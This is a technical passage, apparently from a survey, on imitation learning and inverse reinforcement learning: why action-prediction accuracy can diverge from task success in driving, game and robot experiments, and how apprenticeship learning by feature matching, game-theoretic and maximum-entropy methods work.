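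They also prove that in their setting, where the learner has only recordings, rounding can reduce any learner's performance by an amount of order Tε_q. The gap between Tε_q and T²ε_q is large in long tasks. For T = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, they are 0.1 and 10, before constant factors. Cao and Xie reach the lower rate by training a model of the dynamics along with the policy. The policy runs inside the model, where states should stay close to the expert's, and the robot carries out the resulting list of actions without reacting to what happens along the way. This removes the need for smooth policies, but learning an accurate model of a long task may be difficult.

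### When the expert knows more than the learner

A learner can reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly and still fail if the expert used information missing from the recording. Suppose a van driver reaches a fork and hears over the radio which branch leads to today's customer. Each branch is correct half the time, and the driver always takes the correct one, earning 1 point. The recording contains only camera images, in which the fork looks the same every day. A learner that exactly matches how often the driver turns each way will turn left or right at random and earn half the driver's reward on average.

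Neither more demonstrations nor DAgger would help, because the driver would label identical images "left" on some days and "right" on others. IRL has the same difficulty, because the camera images don't show which branch is rewarded. Without the radio message, no policy can earn more than half a point on average.

Missing information is sometimes harmless. If the radio had only assigned the driver one of two equally good lanes, a learner choosing at random would have done just as well. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for telling harmless cases from harmful ones. Using a diagram of which variables influence which others, the test determines whether the diagram and the demonstrations are enough to make imitation possible. When they are not, numerical details of the expert's behaviour may still make it possible. *Causal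 Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) has a driving example in which imitation is impossible because the learner has no access to the speed limit.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, extend the graphical approach from cloning to IRL. If the learner knows something about the mathematical form of the reward, IRL can sometimes produce a policy that consistently outperforms the expert.

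A learner may also be able to infer the missing information from what has happened so far. A lorry driver knows the weight of the load, and a learner could estimate it from how the lorry has responded over the last few seconds. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) proposes policies that use the history of a run to make such inferences. Disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner can see also create misleading correlations between the recorded states and actions. The method filters these out by using the history as an instrumental variable, a quantity that is related to the recorded state but not to the disturbance.

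Extra inputs can make a cloned policy worse. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and the driver changes pedals once every five seconds. A policy that is given the previous action and always repeats it will agree with the driver in 98 per cent of the recorded frames, but if the car starts from a standstill, it will never move. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that more information can reduce performance in benchmark control tasks and realistic driving settings. Cloning uses inputs that predict the expert's action, whether or not they cause it, and a prediction that works in the states the expert visits may fail in those the learner reaches. Their remedy is to find the true causes by letting the learner act in the environment or by asking the expert. Asking would help the stationary car, because a driver who saw it standing on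 an empty road would press the accelerator.

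## What do experiments show about action accuracy and task performance?

Policies usually get better at both predicting the expert's actions and performing the task when researchers add data or computing power. Between policies of similar scale, however, the more accurate one is sometimes much worse at the task. Researchers normally measure accuracy on *held-out* recordings of the expert, which they don't use for training, and measure performance by letting the policy act and scoring the result.

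DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group ran both tests in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The group recorded pairs of people in the Playroom, a set of simulated rooms with toys and furniture. One person typed an instruction, such as to lift a toy, and the other carried it out. The group held out about 61,000 of the roughly 611,000 episodes.

The simplest agent learned from the rest by behaviour cloning alone. A second had extra training objectives, such as judging whether an instruction belonged with the scene in view. Two more had these objectives and also practised in the Playroom. A separate network, called a discriminator, learned to tell their runs from human ones, and the agents earned reward for runs that it classified as human. For one of the two, half of the practice episodes replayed an instruction recorded from a person instead of using one made up by an agent.

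The two agents that practised were worse than the other two at predicting the held-out movements, but they did better on tasks that involved moving around. People who watched videos of the agents also judged these two successful more often. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Training | Lift an object | Go to a place | Put one object near another | Count objects | Success as judged by people |
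|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 13 | 35 | 14 | 27 | 20 |
| Cloning and extra objectives | 55 | 47 | 19 | 34 | 37 |
| The same, with practice | 76 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 47 |
| The same, with practice on replayed instructions | 79 | 69 | 37 | 28 | 57 |

Practice changed the training objective and gave the agents experience of states they had reached themselves, so these results don't show that agents improve by predicting less accurately. The discriminator was given the agent's observations and the instruction, but not its actions, so an agent could earn reward by reaching a human-like scene through different movements. Cloning was still essential. In a simpler task, putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained with the discriminator but without cloning never improved on its random starting behaviour.

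The group measured accuracy as the logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to each recorded action. This can fall when the agent becomes less confident in its first choice, even if that choice stays the same. The measure also gives every moment equal weight. People took 28 seconds on average to carry out an instruction, and the agent chooses 15 actions per second, so it makes about 420 decisions per instruction. At most of these moments, the person in the recording pressed nothing. If picking up a toy takes one press of the grab key, a policy that predicted everything except that press would be 99.8 per cent accurate but would never pick up the toy.

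Some board game programs are built to win, and others to predict human moves. The Go program AlphaGo learned partly from the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, so strong play at Go doesn't require copying human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) presents the chess model Maia as a way to match the moves that people make at different levels of skill, and extends the approach to predicting their errors. An accurate prediction of a beginner's move will often be a bad move. But AlphaGo Zero and Maia differ in game, aim and training, so comparing them cannot show how a change in accuracy alone affects strength.

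### Driving

Driving researchers call a test on recordings *open-loop* because the policy's choices don't affect its later inputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy controls the vehicle.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They varied the training data, network depth and training procedure. They then compared each network's steering error on held-out recordings with the share of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town.

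Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between mean squared error and completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments in which the expert corrected artificial disturbances, and to 0.77 with recordings from three cameras, two of them pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. A side camera shows roughly what a car that had turned off course would see, so this test covers some of the states that a learner reaches after a mistake. The networks' training was the same in all three cases. However, the choice of the better half depended on the error measure, so the three figures may not cover the same networks.

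*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in nuPlan, a simulator that uses 1,300 hours of real driving. It found a negative relation between the planners' open-loop and closed-loop scores. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's intended path over the next 8 seconds matches the human driver's. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and safe distances, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. The closed-loop test has two versions, one in which other cars replay their recorded movements and one in which they react. All scores run from 0 to 100.

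| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula more than twenty years old that keeps a car in the centre of its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best. PDM-Open, which imitates the human driver more accurately than anything except the replay, receives the centre line of the route and the car's own motion but no information about other traffic.

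Comparing learned planners with rules doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because they differ in much else. Two smaller comparisons come closer. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. They also trained a version of PDM-Open without the centre line. Adding the car's past motion to its inputs raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 and lowered its score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. But accuracy and driving improved together when they added the centre line instead of the past motion, which raised the scores to 85 and 54.

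PDM-Hybrid improves accuracy without any effect on driving. It keeps PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and uses a learned network to bring the rest closer to what a human would do. The network's corrections double the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but leave both closed-loop scores unchanged because the controller that steers the simulated car uses only the first two seconds.

Replaying the human's recorded drive matches the human perfectly but scores only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed, probably because a fixed recording cannot respond when other cars behave differently.

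*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, also found that learned planners led in open-loop tests and IDM led in closed-loop tests. It cautions that the reactive traffic follows a model similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. With replayed traffic, IDM leads PlanCNN by just 3 points. PDM-Closed has a further advantage because it chooses among its 15 variants using a score that closely resembles nuPlan's.

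### Choosing between robot policies

Researchers usually save a policy at many points during training and then pick one version. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) found that picking the one with the lowest loss on held-out recordings, as is standard in supervised learning, can fail badly for robots. With the same training method throughout, the best saved version succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time on a task called Square, while the version with the lowest loss succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time. On a task called Transport, the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 per cent. Holding out more recordings did not help.

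A high loss doesn't always mean inaccurate actions, though. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the two separately. Many current policies generate actions by removing noise, and their loss measures how well the network removes noise that was added to a recording. For two such policies, the loss on held-out recordings rose two- to five-fold during training. With the largest training set, the error in the actions they produced fell by up to 29 per cent over the same period. Stopping training at the lowest loss would therefore have kept a policy with less accurate actions.

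Action error was an unreliable way to choose between policies in Cowling's experiment on a real, low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick out a green ball from two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling tested four current kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, with another 25 held out. The 82 trained versions made 930 attempts. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90. It should be close to −1 for a useful error measure, so ranking the policies by lowest error almost reversed their order by success. The preprint has a single author, at a robotics company, and covers only one task, but it is a rare direct test of current policies on a physical robot.

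The policy with the lowest error, a Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96 per cent of attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Tests on held-out recordings cannot reveal this failure, because the person eventually moves the arm in every recording. The training recordings began with a pause before the person moved. After Cowling removed these pauses and retrained, comparable versions succeeded in 34 of 70 attempts, up from 2 of 40. Their errors on held-out recordings, which also had the pauses removed, looked slightly worse.

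The policies in the reversed ranking learned by different methods. Their errors also cover different lengths of predicted movement, from 24 steps for Diffusion Policy to 100 for ACT, and errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead. SmolVLA and π0.5, which both start from pretrained models, can be compared more fairly because both errors cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent. Among attempts in which the arm started, the rates were 71 and 73 per cent.

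Cowling also trained four versions of SmolVLA on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. Their action errors differed by about 1 per cent, but in ten attempts each, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10. Compared with the ranking of different policies, this is better evidence that policies with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in performance.

### When accuracy and performance improve together

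The clearest evidence that action accuracy and task performance improve together comes from *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023), which used behaviour cloning throughout and varied network size and the amount of training. In eight Atari games, the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and each supplied about a billion recorded decisions. In NetHack, a long and unpredictable dungeon game, the expert was the rule-based program AutoAscend, which supplied up to 55 billion.

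For each amount of computation, Tuyls and colleagues found the network with the lowest held-out loss and measured its average score in the game. In every game, the score rose smoothly as loss fell. In all the Atari games except Space Invaders, the largest training runs reached the expert's score. The best NetHack agent scored 7,784 in the standard test role, well above the 4,504 of the best earlier agent that had learned only from recordings, but less than half of the expert's average of about 17,300. The curve suggested that scores would level off well below the expert's.

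Missing information may contribute to this plateau. AutoAscend tracks what has happened and uses its inventory, but earlier training data left out the inventory. Tuyls and colleagues found that adding the inventory to the learner's input lowered its loss, as did adding up to about 4,000 steps of history. They also chose games that award points frequently, and warn that scores may not rise so smoothly where rewards are rare. In a game that gives a point only for winning, the score could stay at zero for a long time while the loss falls.

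The smooth curve compares networks trained with different amounts of computation, and more computation can improve both measures, so the curve is weaker evidence about two networks of similar scale. Even in NetHack, the best network size depended on the measure. With 40 billion recorded decisions, the fitted curves put the best size at 138 million parameters for the lowest loss but 32 million for the highest score. The exact sizes are uncertain, because a second way of fitting the curves gave similar growth rates for both.

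Cowling examined whether the number of demonstrations explains both action error and task success. For each kind of policy, versions with lower action error tended to succeed more often. For ACT, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.88. A simulation in which success depended only on the number of demonstrations gave −0.89 on average. Among versions of ACT with the same number of demonstrations, the correlation disappeared, so action error added nothing to what the number of demonstrations already predicted.

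More training data doesn't always improve both action accuracy and task success. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 versions of simulated robot policies across 49 tasks. Among five versions saved at different points in training, those with lower ordinary mean squared error always did better. Among five trained on different amounts of data, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so versions with higher error generally did better. Each group is small, but both used the same basic policy, so a change of method is unlikely to explain the opposite results.

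### Errors at the moments that matter

Deviations differ in how much they harm task performance, but the usual prediction error counts them all equally, which explains much of this pattern. Huang and colleagues give the example of a gripper that moves a bottle. Grasping the bottle is brief and requires precision. Carrying it takes much longer, and the gripper can take a higher or lower path without harm. Most of the measured error therefore comes from carrying the bottle, where error matters less.

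Suppose a recording of a robot moving a bottle has 90 steps of carrying and 10 of grasping, and a grasp fails if the gripper is more than 0.5 cm off. One policy is off by 2 cm while carrying and 0.1 cm while grasping. It completes the task with a mean squared error of 3.6. Another is off by 0.5 cm while carrying and 1 cm while grasping. It drops the bottle, but its mean squared error is 0.33. Over the grasping steps alone, the mean squared errors are 0.01 and 1, so the policy that completes the task has the lower error.

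Huang and colleagues built a measure on this principle. A vision-language model marks the segments of each held-out recording where the robot handles an object, needs precision near a target or does something visibly difficult. The measure counts errors only in those segments. It also allows for small timing differences and smooths the predicted actions the same way the robot does in operation.

Across the 27 versions, the adjusted error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary error. Among the five versions trained on different amounts of data, the correlation was +0.90 for the ordinary error and −0.70 for the adjusted one. Correcting only for the size of each action left the correlation at +0.90, so the small size of critical movements doesn't fully explain the improvement. The timing and smoothing adjustments may account for part of it. Tests with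 real robots on four tasks gave results consistent with the simulation.

The measure was less reliable on tasks absent from training, where its rank correlation was −0.69, but this was still better than the ordinary error's −0.36. Huang and colleagues recommend it for comparing versions quickly and do not claim that it can replace trials on a robot. The measure would also miss the most common failure in Cowling's experiment, because a recording of a person who has already started to grasp cannot show whether the robot would have moved.

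Average error hides mistakes in driving too. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar average steering errors and found that one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip. The network that crashed usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and on a recorded drive it made a brief, large steering error in a bend. The two networks had trained with different error measures and different numbers of cameras.

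Long straight stretches can also hide differences in accuracy between networks. Codevilla and colleagues tested three networks on real dashboard videos, in which each network had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78 to 83 per cent, but accuracy in turns ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. The networks did not drive, so the test did not measure how these differences affect driving performance.

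The right weights are hard to guess in advance. A steering error carries a car further off course at high speed, but when Codevilla and colleagues weighted errors by speed, the correlation with completed trips was 0.61, no better than for the unweighted absolute error. They had more success with a measure that counted how often the error exceeded a set fraction of the expert's steering angle. In 12 comparisons, each varying one design choice, this measure identified the best driver 10 times and mean squared error 6 times.

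In IRL too, a large gain in action accuracy can bring little improvement in driving, while a smaller gain can bring a large one. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) compared several IRL algorithms on a simulated highway, where the law-abiding expert drove at an average speed of 2.41 units. A random baseline mispredicted 42.7 per cent of the expert's actions and drove at 1.05. Maximum Margin Planning reduced mispredictions to 27.0 per cent but drove at only 1.07. The paper's own algorithm, which builds new features for the reward, mispredicted 22.9 per cent of actions and drove at 2.31.

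The first 16 percentage points of improvement in action accuracy hardly changed the average speed, while the next 4 brought it close to the expert's. The algorithms also construct rewards differently, so accuracy was not the only thing that changed. Average speed was an incomplete measure of the task. A variant of Maximum Margin Planning mispredicted 24.1 per cent of actions and matched the expert's average speed of 2.41, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert did not do.

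## How can an apprentice match an expert's results without copying actions or knowing the reward?

An apprentice can get as much reward as the expert by matching a few totals, such as the time spent in each lane and the number of collisions, if the unknown reward depends only on those totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on this. It uses recordings of the states the expert visited and ignores the expert's actions, so the apprentice can reach the same totals in a different way.

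### Why matching totals is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that a designer can list *k* features of a state that may matter to the expert, each a number between 0 and 1. If φ(s) stands for the list, the true reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

The designer knows the features but not the weights. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

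A policy's value is the expected total of γ^t w · φ(s_t) over all steps *t*. The weights never change, so they can come outside the sum:

value = w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w · μ.

The vector μ contains the policy's feature expectations, one expected discounted total for each feature. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. If the learner's μ is only close to the expert's μ_E, then

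|w · μ_E − w · μ| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_E − μ‖ ≤ ‖μ_E − μ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a vector is never longer than the sum of the sizes of its entries, which for w is at most 1. A learner whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's has a value gap of at most ε under every reward of this form.

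This argument holds even if the expert is not optimal, but the features must cover what the expert cares about. If they miss part of the true reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest missing reward in any state.

The choice of features determines how much of the expert's behaviour the learner must reproduce. In the 10 by 10 grid, suppose the only feature equals 1 in every cell except the goal, where it is 0. Its total is 18 on every shortest route, so a learner that goes up first matches an expert that goes right first. With a separate feature for each of the 100 cells, only the expert's route would match.

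### The search for a matching policy

A designer cannot simply write down a policy with the right totals. Abbeel and Ng instead make repeated use of a reinforcement learning program that finds the best policy for any reward it receives. Their "max-margin" algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick a policy at random and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin *t*.
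3. Stop if *t* is at most ε.
4. Find the best policy for these weights by reinforcement learning.
5. Calculate the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the IRL step because it infers a reward that could explain why the expert behaves differently from the learner. The calculation is the same as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, with the expert's μ_E on one side and the μ values of the learner's policies on the other. The margin *t* is also the distance from μ_E to the nearest point that a mixture of the earlier policies can reach.

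Suppose a road has two lanes and a verge, the features are "in the left lane" and "in the right lane", and γ = 0.9. A car that starts in the left lane and stays there has feature expectations (10, 0). The expert uses both lanes in every run and has feature expectations (6, 4). The learner's first policy is random. It leaves the car on the verge most of the time and has feature expectations (2, 1).

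The gap between the expert and this policy is (4, 3), so the margin *t* is 5 and the weights are 0.8 for the left lane and 0.6 for the right. The best policy for that reward always drives on the left, which adds (10, 0) to the list. The nearest mixture of the two policies is (5.57, 0.55), at a distance of 3.47 from the expert. Nearly all of the remaining gap is in the right lane, so the next weights are 0.12 and 0.99. The best policy for those weights always drives on the right, which adds (0, 10). The expert's (6, 4) lies on the line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

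When the algorithm stops, for any weights, at least one policy on the list is as good as the expert, to within ε. Which policy that is depends on the expert's true weights, which are unknown. If the expert cares only about the left lane, always driving on the left earns 10 against the expert's 6, while always driving on the right earns nothing. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could inspect the policies and choose one, and show that *k* + 1 candidates are enough.

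Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies. At the start of each run, it picks the left-lane policy with probability 0.6 or the right-lane policy with probability 0.4, and follows it until the end. Its feature expectations are 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10) = (6, 4), so its mean value is 6w₁ + 4w₂, the same as the expert's for every w. But no single run resembles the expert's, because the learner never changes lane.

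The weights found during learning are not estimates of the expert's preferences either. The last set gave almost no reward for the lane where the expert spent most of its time, because the learner was already spending enough time there.

Their second algorithm, the projection method, replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a formula. It keeps a single point μ̄, which represents a mixture of the policies found so far, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. When reinforcement learning returns a new policy with feature expectations μ, the method moves μ̄ along the line towards μ and stops at the point closest to the expert:

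μ̄_new = μ̄ + [ (μ − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖² ] (μ − μ̄).

In the road example, the distances again start at 5 and 3.47 but continue with 2.12 and 1.78, because the method cannot drop the random first policy from the mixture in one step. On the 128 by 128 grid, however, the two algorithms approached the expert at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster.

### How many rounds and demonstrations the theorems require

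Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ).

Their second theorem allows for the fact that the learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value gap is at most ε if the number of demonstrations *m* satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The 128 by 128 grid had 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. With γ at 0.99, the largest possible value was 100. For a value gap of at most 10 with 95 per cent probability, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. In the experiment, the apprentice came close to the expert's performance with only a few.

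The theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient in every task. Its proof requires all 64 estimated totals to be within 0.625 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 100, so that the guarantee holds even for the worst combination of errors and weights. In the grid, however, each block had a 90 per cent chance of carrying no reward, and a wrong total for such a block has no effect on the value. When Abbeel and Ng told the algorithm which blocks carried rewards, it needed fewer demonstrations. The bound on rounds is also conservative. For the same numbers it is about 41,000 before a constant factor, whereas 30 rounds were enough for useful results in their driving experiment.

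### Five styles of driving

In this experiment, a simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any lane or onto either verge, but it couldn't slow down, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

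One of the researchers demonstrated five styles, each for two minutes:

- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge.
- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars.
- *Right lane nasty*: stay on the right-hand verge, but return to the road to hit cars.
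- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle lane and ignore the other cars.

The table gives the share of time, in per cent, that the demonstrator and then the learner spent in each situation.

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right-hand verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
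| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Most of the figures agree to within about 4 percentage points. The largest differences are in the nasty style, where the learner spent 15 points less of its time in the middle lane than the demonstrator, but slightly more in collisions. If only hitting cars mattered, the learner did better than the demonstrator in this style, even though it matched the demonstrator's lane use less closely.

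Nobody could calculate a value gap, because the demonstrator never wrote down a reward. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the learner reproduced each style qualitatively. They chose each policy by inspection after 30 rounds, so the result depended partly on human judgement.

The weights behind the chosen policies mostly make sense. For the nice style, the weight was −0.077 for a collision and +0.032 for the right lane. But the middle and left lanes had almost the same weight (0.0078 and 0.0077), although the demonstrator preferred the middle lane to the left.

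### Doing better than a poor expert

A learner that matches the expert's totals does no worse than the expert but also no better, so a poor expert produces an equally poor learner. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that the learner can do better than the expert if the sign of each feature's effect on the reward is known. The designer has to define the features so that more of each is never worse, for instance by measuring freedom from collisions instead of collisions.

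They treat learning as a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy or a mixture of policies. An opponent chooses the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The learner's best guaranteed advantage is

v* = max over mixtures, min over w, of ( w · μ − w · μ_E ).

This number is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for the chosen reward, which is at least as good as the expert's.

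If the learner can exceed the expert on every feature at once, v* is positive. Suppose both lanes of the two-lane road are good, and a poor expert spends half its time on the verge, giving it feature expectations of (3, 2). A mixture with feature expectations of (5.5, 4.5) beats this expert by 2.5 under every permitted set of weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms would aim for (3, 2), including the time on the verge.

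Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. It then shrinks every feature's weight, most where the learner is furthest ahead, so features on which the learner lags count for more in the next round. The final learner picks one of these policies at random for each run.

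The number of rounds grows with log *k* instead of *k* log *k*. The bound on demonstrations also no longer has a factor of *k*, which reduces it for the grid from about 100,000 to about 14,000 if all other calculations are exact. Syed and Schapire believe their tighter analysis of demonstrations applies to the projection method too.

They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

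| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Departures from the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The game method produced the same results with the bad expert's demonstrations as with no expert, so the demonstrations seem to have contributed little. The improvement came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad.

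That knowledge could be wrong about what the expert wants. If the bad expert really was trying to hit cars, the projection method succeeded and the game method failed. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

### Choosing among the policies that match

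Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng have no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that adds no preferences of its own. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form:

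P(path) = exp( θ · f(path) ) / Z.

Here f(path) contains the feature totals along the path, θ contains the reward weights, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

To find θ, the algorithm compares the expert's average feature totals with those the model predicts. It raises the weight of each feature whose total is higher for the expert and lowers the weight of each whose total is lower, until the totals match. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, so the learner earns as much reward as the expert even if θ is not the expert's true reward. These weights also maximize the probability of the recorded paths under this model.

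A model that assigns probabilities to whole paths can give different results from one that assigns them at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. A model that divides probability equally at each junction gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, and these probabilities change for the journey back. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

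They tested the model on over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the model used 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's. Choosing the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, Maximum Margin Planning 75.3 per cent, and the best version of a junction-by-junction model 77.7 per cent. The differences are statistically significant but small. These percentages measure how well a model predicts drivers' routes, which is closer to action agreement than to the value gap.

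The simple formula can give wrong predictions when outcomes are uncertain. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe detour and a risky shortcut. Half the time, the shortcut reaches a goal worth 1, and otherwise it ends in a state worth −100, so its average value is −49.5. But a model that scores whole paths treats the lucky path as something the agent can choose, with only a small penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. It can therefore predict that a sensible agent would take the shortcut.

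The remedy is to maximise *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The resulting policy chooses actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp( Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s) ), with V_soft(s) = log Σ exp Q_soft(s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions. Q_soft is calculated like the ordinary Q, except that V_soft takes the place of the value of the next state. An action that is slightly worse than another is then slightly less likely, so the model can treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes.

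### What the totals leave out

Matching does not constrain behavior that the features leave out. On the two-lane road, suppose the expert changes lanes to avoid slower cars, but the designer measured only which lane the car was in. A learner that mixes "always left" with "always right" matches the expert's lane use exactly but hits slower cars. The bound on the value gap fails here because the true reward depends on collisions, which φ does not include.

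Maximum entropy doesn't solve this problem. If the car can't use the verge but can choose either lane at every step, the maximum entropy policy chooses left with probability 0.6 each time. It has the right totals, (6, 4), but changes lane in 48 per cent of steps. A designer who had thought of lane changes could add a feature for them, and the policy would then change lanes as often as the expert.

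Policies with the same feature expectations can also differ in how much their totals vary between runs, because feature expectations are averages. The expert's total for the left lane may be 6 in every run. The mixture's total is 10 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the other four, a standard deviation of 4.9. The policy that chooses afresh at every step has a standard deviation of about 1.1. All three have the same mean value under every reward of the form w · φ.

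The spread still matters when a single bad run is unacceptable. If a delivery firm loses a contract whenever a run's left-lane total is below 5, the expert never loses a contract, but the mixture loses one in 40 per cent of runs. This penalty depends on the total for the whole run, so it is not a weighted sum of features of the car's present position. To express it, the designer would have to include the running total in the state and add a feature for a low total at the end.

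### Replacing the features with a classifier

To avoid leaving anything out, a designer could use a separate feature for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016) study this extreme case in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The feature expectations then become the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. An apprentice that matches the expert's occupancy measure is guaranteed to match the expert's value under any reward that is a function of state and action.

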